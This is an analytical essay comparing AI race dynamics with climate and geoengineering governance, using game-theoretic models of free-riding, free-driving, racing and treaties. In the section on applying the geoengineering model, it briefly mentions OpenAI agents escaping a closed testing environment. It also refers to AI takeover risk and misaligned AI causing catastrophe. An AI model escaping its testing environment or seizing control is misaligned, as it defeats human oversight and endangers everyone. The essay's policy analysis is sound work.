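This view fits AI in some respects. A few companies and their investors would capture much of the gain from winning the AI race. A ban on training more powerful models would threaten the main business of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so Colgan and colleagues' term "existential" would apply to them more than to Google, which has other sources of income. Also, if the United States and China account for most frontier development, each bears a large share of the harm from its own carelessness, so free-riding between them explains less of the shortfall in precaution, and domestic politics may explain more.

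The climate comparison is weaker for the groups on the other side. Owners of coastal property have a reason to organize because warming threatens a particular asset of theirs. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so no group has a stronger reason to organize than the rest. The people who have organized against AI companies are often worried about electricity bills, jobs or a data center nearby. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that safety advocates badly need this wider coalition because they would struggle to win future fights on their own.

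Such a coalition may win measures that do little to reduce catastrophic risk, like a local ban that moves a data center to another county. It could also slow AI development without intending to. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States.

AI developers have interests on both sides. Colgan and colleagues allow for this in climate politics, giving the example of an oil rig in a hurricane zone. But an oil company can expect to survive considerable warming, while an AI company might not survive a catastrophe it caused. If its leaders take that risk seriously, they have a reason, which an oil company lacks, to want limits. Distributive conflict can therefore explain the fight over American AI laws better than it explains why more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing down.

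### What it would mean for a treaty

If the main obstacle is at home, penalties for countries that stay out of a treaty may not help, because the groups that block domestic rules can also block the treaty. In the United States, a treaty is easier to block than a law. A law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, while a treaty needs two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. With the 56 seats that Hashim thought the Democrats might win, they would need 4 Republicans for the law and 11 for the treaty.

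If this view is right, supporters of a treaty would first have to change the balance of interests. Green's *Existential Politics* proposes doing this for climate through international rules on tax, finance and trade, which would create new owners of green assets and constrain the owners of fossil ones. An AI counterpart might be public funding for companies that test and secure AI systems, because these companies would profit from strict rules and could lobby for them. Governments could also compensate those who would lose from a slowdown. Compensating construction workers is easier to defend than compensating an AI company's shareholders, but the shareholders have more power to block a treaty.

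Winning the domestic fight would not remove the need for an agreement. In the two-country version of the climate model, governments free of any lobby would still do only half of what would be best for both. A promise by the United States to slow down if China did might win over Americans who fear losing the race. But if opinion on AI resembles opinion on climate, adding substantial limits that apply whatever China does would make the offer more popular at home and more persuasive abroad.

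## The view that one actor can impose the risk on everyone

Free-riding and domestic conflict explain why governments do too little about a shared danger, but an actor can also endanger everyone by doing too much. *Playing God*, by the economists Wagner and Weitzman, contrasts the free-riders of climate policy with "free drivers", who can cheaply set the level of something that affects everyone and who set it to suit themselves. The example is solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If advanced AI works the same way, one reckless or mistaken developer could cause a catastrophe, however careful the others were.

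### The country that wants the most cooling

Volcanoes cool the planet in this way too. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or so. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, estimated that offsetting this century's expected warming would cost a few billion dollars a year. At that price, any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone.

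Countries would disagree about how much cooling they wanted. Weitzman calls cooling a "gob" because it can be good or bad, depending on who gets it and how much. He also assumes that other countries can't easily reverse the cooling, so the country that wants the most decides the amount for all of them.

Suppose three countries want 0, 1 and 3 units of cooling, and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the actual level and the level it wants. If the second country supplies 1 unit, the third adds 2 more, and nobody can remove them.

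| Level of cooling | Loss to the country wanting 0 | Loss to the country wanting 1 | Loss to the country wanting 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no geoengineering) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 (the median) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4/3 (the best level) | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 3 (the free driver's choice) | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

The free driver's choice is worse than no geoengineering. A treaty between the first two countries would achieve nothing, because the third would still choose 3, whereas a treaty to cut emissions helps a little even if only a few countries join.

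### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposes a world assembly in which countries vote on the level of cooling, with votes in proportion to population. Raising the level would take three quarters of the votes, while lowering it would take only one quarter. He makes increases harder because he thinks too much cooling is more dangerous than too little.

In his model, each unit of cooling above a person's ideal costs that person θ, and each unit below it costs 1 − θ. Let F be the share of people who already have as much cooling as they want, or more. A small increase costs each of them θ per unit and saves everyone else 1 − θ, so it reduces the total loss if

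(1 − F)(1 − θ) > F·θ, which simplifies to 1 − F > θ.

The left side of the simplified condition is the share of voters who want more cooling, so an increase is worthwhile exactly when that share exceeds θ. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, θ is 3/4. Weitzman (2018), in *Thinking about SG*, adds that the right majority is two thirds if too much cooling is twice as bad, and four fifths if it is four times as bad.

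If the three countries have equal populations, a proposal to go from 0 to 1 gets two thirds of the votes. It passes under a two-thirds rule but fails under a three-quarters rule. A proposal to go from 1 to 3 gets only one third and fails under both.

The result depends on losses rising in a straight line, at the same rate for everyone. With the squared losses in the table, a simple majority would stop at 1, slightly below the best level. Weitzman thinks free-driving may still be easier to solve than free-riding, because countries don't have to agree on who pays. But he calls his proposal naive and has no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit on its sovereignty. The free driver has the least reason to accept, because it gets exactly what it wants without the assembly.

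### How other countries could push back

Countries that object to the cooling might be able to undo it. They could neutralize the particles with another chemical or release a gas that warms the planet. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, model two countries that can each cool or warm the planet at a cost. Suppose one wants 4°C of cooling and the other wants none. Each loses the squared distance from its ideal, plus half the square of its own intervention. Their model then gives these outcomes:

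| Outcome | Net cooling | Loss to the country wanting 4°C | Loss to the country wanting none | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driver acts alone | 2.7°C | 5.3 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Both intervene | 1.6°C | 17.3 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| Both agree to do nothing | 0°C | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Both agree on joint cooling | 1.8°C | 5.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

When both countries intervene, one cools the planet by 4.8°C while the other warms it by 3.2°C, and both end up worse off than if the free driver had acted unopposed. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. The prospect of one can make the free driver more willing to cooperate. Without counter-geoengineering, its loss is 5.3 whether it acts alone or cools jointly, so it gains nothing from cooperating. When the other country can counter the cooling, acting alone leads to a loss of 17.3.

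But both countries would also prefer a moratorium to a clash, and in this example a moratorium is worse overall than letting the free driver have its way. Heyen and colleagues assume that the countries adopt the moratorium if they disagree about which treaty is better.

Other countries could also weaken the free driver's motive by cutting their emissions more, because the planet would then warm less and the free driver would want less cooling. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, call this reason to cut emissions an "anti-driver incentive". It competes with the temptation to cut less and rely partly on geoengineering.

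McEvoy and colleagues give one five-country example, with values they consider extreme, in which a unit of excess cooling does almost 15 times as much harm as a unit of wanted cooling does good. The four countries that want little cooling then cut emissions so much that the free driver does no geoengineering. Total cuts reach the level that would be best for the group in a world without geoengineering, but the four cut 1.22 units each and the free driver only 0.12. With Weitzman's ratio of three to one, and preferences based on an index of vulnerability to climate change, the two incentives almost cancel out. Total cuts without a treaty are then about 0.99, compared with 1 in a world without geoengineering.

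### Applying the model to advanced AI

The closest AI counterpart to geoengineering is deploying a powerful system. Even testing one may put everyone at risk, since the OpenAI agents that escaped in July were in a closed testing environment. Deployment brings the developer revenue, and perhaps gains from being first, while the risk falls on everyone. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that firms may benefit from releasing powerful models that other people can then use maliciously.

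Suppose a system would earn its developer 10 and cause an expected harm of 2 to each of ten parties, including the developer. The developer would gain 8 overall, while the group as a whole would lose 10. The problem is too much action, which the developer can cause alone.

One could also call this free-riding, since the developer fails to supply restraint. But if the risk depends on the most dangerous system anyone deploys, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint by all but one developer may achieve nothing. An AI treaty would then have to include the most eager developer, whereas a climate treaty can do some good without the least willing country.

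A free driver, unlike a free-rider, would oppose a binding agreement that covered all its rivals. The AI company employees who asked in July for help in slowing down are therefore not free drivers. But their restraint would not be enough to prevent the risk if a single company or state disagreed and went ahead.

The comparison is also weaker because Weitzman's free driver gets the temperature it wants, while an AI catastrophe would harm the developer too. A developer would deploy a dangerous system only if it valued its gains more than its own share of the harm, or if it was wrong about the danger.

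### The unilateralist's curse

Such mistakes become more likely as the number of developers grows, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member goes ahead only if it judges that the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N members has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

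1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one deploys it is 41%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen, because the most optimistic developer determines whether the system is deployed.

The formula assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

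One remedy is for each member to demand more evidence before acting, because its own estimate matters only if everyone else has decided against the step. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone member should go ahead on any positive estimate, but in a group of four, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. Members can also leave the decision to someone else. In the earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the group's bias toward action, though they prefer deferring to laws and institutions that discourage acting alone.

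The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a good treaty needs five governments to ratify it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. Weitzman's assembly reduces this problem because it does not require unanimity.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done good overall if everyone had followed it in the past. This history is a good reason not to apply the principle to every invention, but a weaker reason for letting one developer decide about a system that could kill most of humanity, because a single mistake could outweigh all the earlier gains.

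### Could one actor really go it alone?

A country that began geoengineering alone might face sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* argues that these penalties would be immediate and fall on that country alone, while the benefits would take years to appear and would be shared by the whole world. A rational government would therefore probably look for partners.

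The technical requirements also rule out many countries. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a program that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century and would need a hundred or more specialized aircraft. According to *New paper*, the Salata Institute's summary of their work, only the United States and China could carry out such a program over other countries' objections.

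Retaliation is least convincing as a safeguard against great powers and actors seeking a strategic advantage. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018) reports the view that sanctions or military threats might deter a small state from geoengineering, but that there may be few ways to stop a determined great power. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for a strategic advantage, which might make them more willing to accept the penalties.

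The same two countries lead in AI, and the threat of retaliation might hold them back there too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that builds AI far more capable than people might keep control of it and threaten its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would probably threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, for example with cyberattacks.

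This kind of deterrence depends on knowing what a rival is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is its weakness. A fleet of a hundred aircraft is much easier to spot than progress inside a data center. There is also less room for delay than in geoengineering. The cooling fades soon after the spraying stops, but sabotage would have to come before the dangerous AI system got out of control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. That may be true, but a state would still have to notice the rival's project before it could act.

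Training a frontier model is expensive, but the difference in cost between AI and geoengineering is smaller than geoengineering's reputation for being cheap suggests. Weitzman's estimate for geoengineering had risen to about $8 billion a year by 2018, and SRM360 puts it in the tens of billions. When McEvoy and colleagues added a fixed cost to their model, it either stopped the free driver completely or made no difference to how much cooling the free driver chose. By the same logic, high costs limit the number of possible free drivers in AI but do little to restrain a developer that expects to earn more than it spends.

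Falling costs only partly answer the objection. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that money and hardware are not secure barriers, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning with far less computing power. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, more developers will reach that level as it gets cheaper, and the unilateralist's curse will get worse. If only the most capable systems of the day are dangerous, the number of possible free drivers may stay small. Each would then have reason to adjust its speed to what the others did, which Weitzman's model leaves out.

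## The view that AI is a race among a few actors

In a race, each actor's best speed depends on how fast the others are going. People who see AI development this way broadly agree that only a few companies and two governments matter at the frontier, that the winner stands to gain a great deal, and that a catastrophe would hit the winner along with everyone else. The optimists among them think cooperation should be easier than on climate, because a handful of actors who would all suffer from a disaster have a strong reason to agree not to cause one. The pessimists think the prize is so large that each actor will keep racing anyway.

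### The case that cooperation is easier than on climate

The three-member limit on self-enforcing treaties does little harm when there are few actors. Two or three actors can all join. With five, a treaty of three still achieves 11 of a possible 25 units of restraint.

That model still assumes each actor is tempted to leave the work to others. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questions whether this temptation exists in AI. In one of her games, two players decide whether to build a powerful AI system. A player that builds loses 1. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster, a player that built alone takes 10 from the other. The expected payoffs are as follows, with player A's first.

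| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player that builds alone has equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 10, so on average it loses the 1 it put in, and waiting would have been better. But if the other player builds, building gives −6 and waiting gives −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they expect the others to leave. Players in a stag hunt will cooperate if they are confident that the others will too, so nobody has to punish defectors.

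In a 2023 Time article, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person sprints, thinking that someone else might sprint anyway and would be less careful. She also pointed out that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

Caution can be the best response even to a reckless rival. In another of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and AI that does not share its developer's goals has only a 7% chance of causing doom. A player still does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. This result depends on the rival being able and willing to use that work.

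### The case that the prize keeps everyone racing

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues the opposite about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3, humanity 4 | A 1, B 4, humanity 2 |
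| A races | A 4, B 1, humanity 2 | A 2, B 2, humanity 1 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it ends in the worst outcome for humanity.

The essay argues that climate change also starts out as a prisoner's dilemma, but turns into a stag hunt as the damage grows. Countries interact repeatedly, they can all see the harm, and they gain less from polluting as the climate gets worse. With AGI, by contrast, a lead may grow over time, the first to succeed may settle the contest permanently, and rivals can't easily see each other's progress or failures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a similar view in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he called climate treaties a "dramatically easier problem" than a treaty on AI safety.

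*Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that racing alone has a payoff of 4 only if the racer can control what it builds. If racing makes a loss of control likely, the payoff falls toward 1 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Grace's game, which sets the chance of disaster at 50%, can change in the other direction, becoming a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45%. At 10%, for example, a player that builds alone can expect to gain 7. The two sides therefore disagree less about game theory than about how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and how much winning is worth.

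### How much risk would an actor accept?

Suppose a developer gains 1 if it deploys a system safely and loses 9 if the system causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the developer can expect

(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p,

so it deploys if the risk is below 10%. Suppose the world as a whole, including the developer, would gain 3 or lose 97. Its expected gain is 3 − 100p, so it would stop at 3%. The developer accepts more risk because it gets a third of the gain but bears less than a tenth of the loss. If its share of the gain were as small as its share of the loss, it would stop at 3% too.

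Now add a rival that will deploy its own system, at a 10% risk, if the developer waits. Coming second costs the developer 1. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−9) = −1.8.

Deploying is better as long as 1 − 10p is greater than −1.8, so the developer accepts a risk of up to 28%. If the rival reasons the same way and accepts a 28% risk, the developer's limit rises to 42%.

These figures assume that only one of them deploys, for example because the first system lets its owner stop the other. If the rival deployed anyway, and its system could cause a separate catastrophe, the developer would face both risks. The developer's limit would then be 20% instead of 28%, even if it still won the prize for coming first.

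When both systems carry the same risk, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether the developer should deploy first. Its expected payoff is (1 − p) − 9p if it deploys first and −(1 − p) − 9p if the rival does. The expected loss from catastrophe, 9p, is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better unless catastrophe is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that the prospect of a bigger catastrophe won't slow a race that has already begun.

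The effect occurs only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival would keep waiting as long as the developer did, waiting is worth 0 and the limit goes back to 10%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives this limit in general as W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the limit, and a stag hunt above it however bad it would be to come second.

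The essay uses this formula to answer the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. That would be true only for someone who considers winning as good as doom is bad. One reader replied that some leaders might feel this way if they expected superintelligence to save them from aging and death.

### More teams and better-informed teams

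Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, is how much the teams mind losing to each other.

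Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

s·e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(e·n).

With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

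| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Knowledge makes it more dangerous because the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the lead may be small. Less hostility makes the race much safer. If hostility (e) is 0.5, two uninformed teams take no risk, and with five teams the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on µ, which measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners.

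*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* narrows the finding about knowledge with a later model, in which public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this reduces the danger more than learning that they are close increases it.

### Race models from 2025 and 2026

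Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat both conclusions as possible outcomes of one game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Let A be the payoff from getting AGI first, B the payoff from coming second, and x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

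(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 25%, the left side is 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is less than 2. If the cost is more than 2, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because once one country accelerates, the other bears the cost whatever it does.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a strategy and stick to it every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 1, so that accelerating is tempting. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay careful if they gain just 0.11 more per round from careful development than from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, they have to gain 1 more. Countries that expect AGI soon are therefore harder to keep in an agreement.

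*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* accepts that such cooperation is possible before a race starts, but assumes that the race has already started and that the rival will keep accelerating. It proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. In its deployment example, equal sharing would remove the advantage of coming first.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time. In the earlier example, racing together adds 20% a year to their profits, and they race if the annual risk of disaster is below 10%. Suppose the 20% is a 30% gain from a firm's own progress minus a 10% loss from its rival's. If the risk is between 10% and 15%, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. Above 15%, racing is no longer stable.

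Secrecy makes this restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. If the annual risk is 11% and firms discount future profits at 30% a year, a safe pace can last only if new models stay hidden for about 13 months or less. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals do. If the firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

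*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always play safe earn 59 each. A player who always plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6, unless there is a disaster. Only the unsafe player loses its winnings in a disaster, so the risk must be high to deter unsafe play.

| Game | Only racing is stable | Racing and restraint are both stable | Only restraint is stable |
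|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Below 45% | 45% to 90% | Above 90% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good | Below 10% | 10% or more | Only if doom is certain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with the numbers above | Below 10% a year | 10% to 15% a year | Above 15% a year |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Below 52% | 52% to 92% | Above 92% |

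The limits vary so much because each game assumes different payoffs, so we can't infer the real limit from any of these games. But all four have a middle range in which the outcome depends on expectations about the rival.

The gap between the actors also affects whether they race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can pause or race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races. When the states are almost level, they tend to race. When one is far ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other cuts corners to catch up. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause.

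### How large do the actors think the risk is?

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it is probably not negligible. The game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk if a takeover is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown and the other three supported it, as one would expect if they think they are in a stag hunt.

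These are estimates for AI in general, though, and a developer's decision depends on how it compares its own system with its rivals'. In the deployment example, a developer that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 10% still deploys. A developer that thinks its own system is safer has even more reason to deploy, and both developers can believe this at once.

Companies are racing, but that doesn't show they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities hurry because of what they believe about the horses, and they may be wrong. Companies could also be racing in a stag hunt, where racing is one of two stable outcomes.

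The American government has mostly talked about winning the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Its authors do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. If the Chinese government would hold back as long as the United States did, the cancellation effect would not apply, and each country's fear of the other would be the main obstacle.

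### Would a lead last, and how many actors are there?

A lead in AI is worth more the longer it lasts. Aschenbrenner thinks a country a few months behind on AGI could fall behind permanently, because AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a decisive one. Rendall and colleagues also report opposing views. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

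The second view has some historical support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Toby Ord of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies got past its security, and Ord expects similar leaks to keep rival AI teams close behind the leader. If the developer in the deployment example lost nothing by coming second, it would accept a risk of up to 19% instead of 28%. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has less room for safety when rivals are close behind.

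Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. If several developers offered similar systems, competition would pass much of this value on to customers, and the winner of the race would gain less. A company or country that kept its lead could keep far more of the value, while everyone would still bear the risk of catastrophe.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. In the coalition model, three identical firms could sustain an agreement, but xAI, Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are also in the race. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. With seven identical developers, a treaty of three would achieve 13 units of restraint out of a possible 49.

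An agreement between governments would need fewer parties. If the United States and China each controlled their own developers, only two parties would have to agree, and a full treaty would be possible under the coalition model. In a stag hunt, each government would still need a way to check that the other was holding back. A prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from winning the race.

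## Risk from capability rather than accumulated emissions

Climate damage grows with total emissions, to which almost every country contributes. Only a few developers are in the AI race, and the danger seems to depend less on their combined activity than on what the most capable system can do, or on how the least careful developer handles the technology.

### Why every tonne counts the same

Warming from carbon dioxide rises with the total amount people have emitted. Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate in the *Summary for Policymakers* of a 2021 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which implies 1.1°C of warming. Actual human-caused warming was about the same, because warming from other gases and cooling from air pollution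 roughly cancelled out.

Warming rises almost in a straight line with cumulative emissions, so a tonne from a Chinese power station does as much harm as a tonne from a Danish car. To stop the warming, the world has to bring net emissions down to zero, and the amount it emits before then largely determines how warm the planet gets. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without passing a given temperature, at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C. At the current 43.3 billion tonnes a year, that will last about three and a half years. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports a UN Environment Programme calculation that five years at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, and the IPCC's coefficient gives the same answer.

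Governments can divide a carbon budget, even if they disagree about how. China produces 32% of fossil emissions and has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get 48 billion of the 150 billion tonnes if shares followed current fossil emissions, and about 25 billion if they followed population. A third method would count past emissions. By 2019, North America had produced 23% of the historical total, Europe 16% and East Asia 12%, according to *A scientific overview of climate change*.

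### Barrett's types of public good

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods into five types by whose efforts determine the supply. Four are relevant here; the fifth, coordination, covers common technical standards.

| Type | What the supply depends on | Barrett's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Cutting emissions, protecting the ozone layer |
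| Single best effort | The most successful single effort | Asteroid defense, knowledge |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear test bans, non-proliferation |

Alignment research is closest to a single-best-effort good. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, puts the technical problems of making superintelligent AI safe in this class, and expects governments in charge of AI to make a serious attempt to solve them if they aren't racing. Free-riding harms such goods less, because one actor may want the result enough to pay for all of it. In the earlier example, none of the four developers would pay 6 alone for a safety technique worth 4 to each. If it were worth 7 to one of them, that developer would pay and the other three would get it free. But the technique protects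 the world only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it, so its adoption is a weakest-link problem.

Security is a weakest-link problem too. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If several developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief will target the one that is easiest to steal, so better security at the others achieves little. However, developers have more reason to guard their weights than countries have to cut emissions, because a theft could hand their product to a rival. Poor security at a start-up does no harm as long as its model is too weak to be dangerous.

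Restraint in training AI fits the category of goods that Barrett calls mutual restraint, which need no cost sharing but are hard to enforce. The claim about cost sharing fits AI poorly, because a developer that holds back gives up revenue and may want compensation. Norms can help with enforcement. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Barrett attributes to a strong taboo. Grace thinks a similar taboo could form around superintelligence if the powers able to build it understood the danger. That taboo would be harder to sustain, because each new generation of AI is also useful.

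### Three developers

Suppose three developers pose independent risks of catastrophe of 1%, 2% and 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 7.8%.

The table also covers the case where the risks overlap completely, meaning that any flaw that defeats a more careful developer also defeats the less careful ones. The total risk is then the largest of the three individual risks.

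| | Independent risks | Completely overlapping risks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.8% | 5% |
| The most careful developer removes its risk | 6.9% | 5% |
| The least careful developer halves its risk | 5.4% | 2.5% |

In both cases, halving the largest risk helps more than removing the smallest. But when the risks are independent, removing a percentage point lowers the total by nearly the same amount whichever developer does it. If the least careful developer cut its risk from 5% to 4%, the total would also fall to 6.9%. Small independent risks therefore add up much as emissions do, and the least careful developer matters more mainly because it has more risk to remove.

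This changes when one developer is far more dangerous than the others. If the third developer's risk were 50%, eliminating the first developer's 1% risk would lower the total by only half a percentage point. If the risks overlap completely, the first developer's precautions don't reduce the total at all, which makes safety a pure weakest-link good.

If these were annual risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 56%. But a year without a catastrophe need not cause any lasting damage, whereas every year of emissions leaves the planet warmer.

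### No budget to share

Countries can trade emission permits because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. But if nine AI developers stay well below a dangerous level of capability, that doesn't make it safe for a tenth to go above it, so a limit on capability has to apply to each developer in full. Regulators could in principle set a limit on total risk and divide that, for example by allowing each of three developers a 1% risk of catastrophe, but they would need to measure such risks far better than anyone now can.

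Small actors also contribute differently to the two risks. Even a small emitter adds some warming each year, about 0.0002°C for a country with 1% of global fossil emissions. A developer far behind the frontier adds almost no catastrophic risk until its systems approach the dangerous level of capability, and then it may add as much as the leader.

How soon that happens depends on the pace of progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had earlier found that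 they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A developer whose models handle tasks a tenth as long as the leader's is therefore about a year behind at the new pace, rather than nearly two. A treaty that initially left such developers out would have to bring them in sooner.

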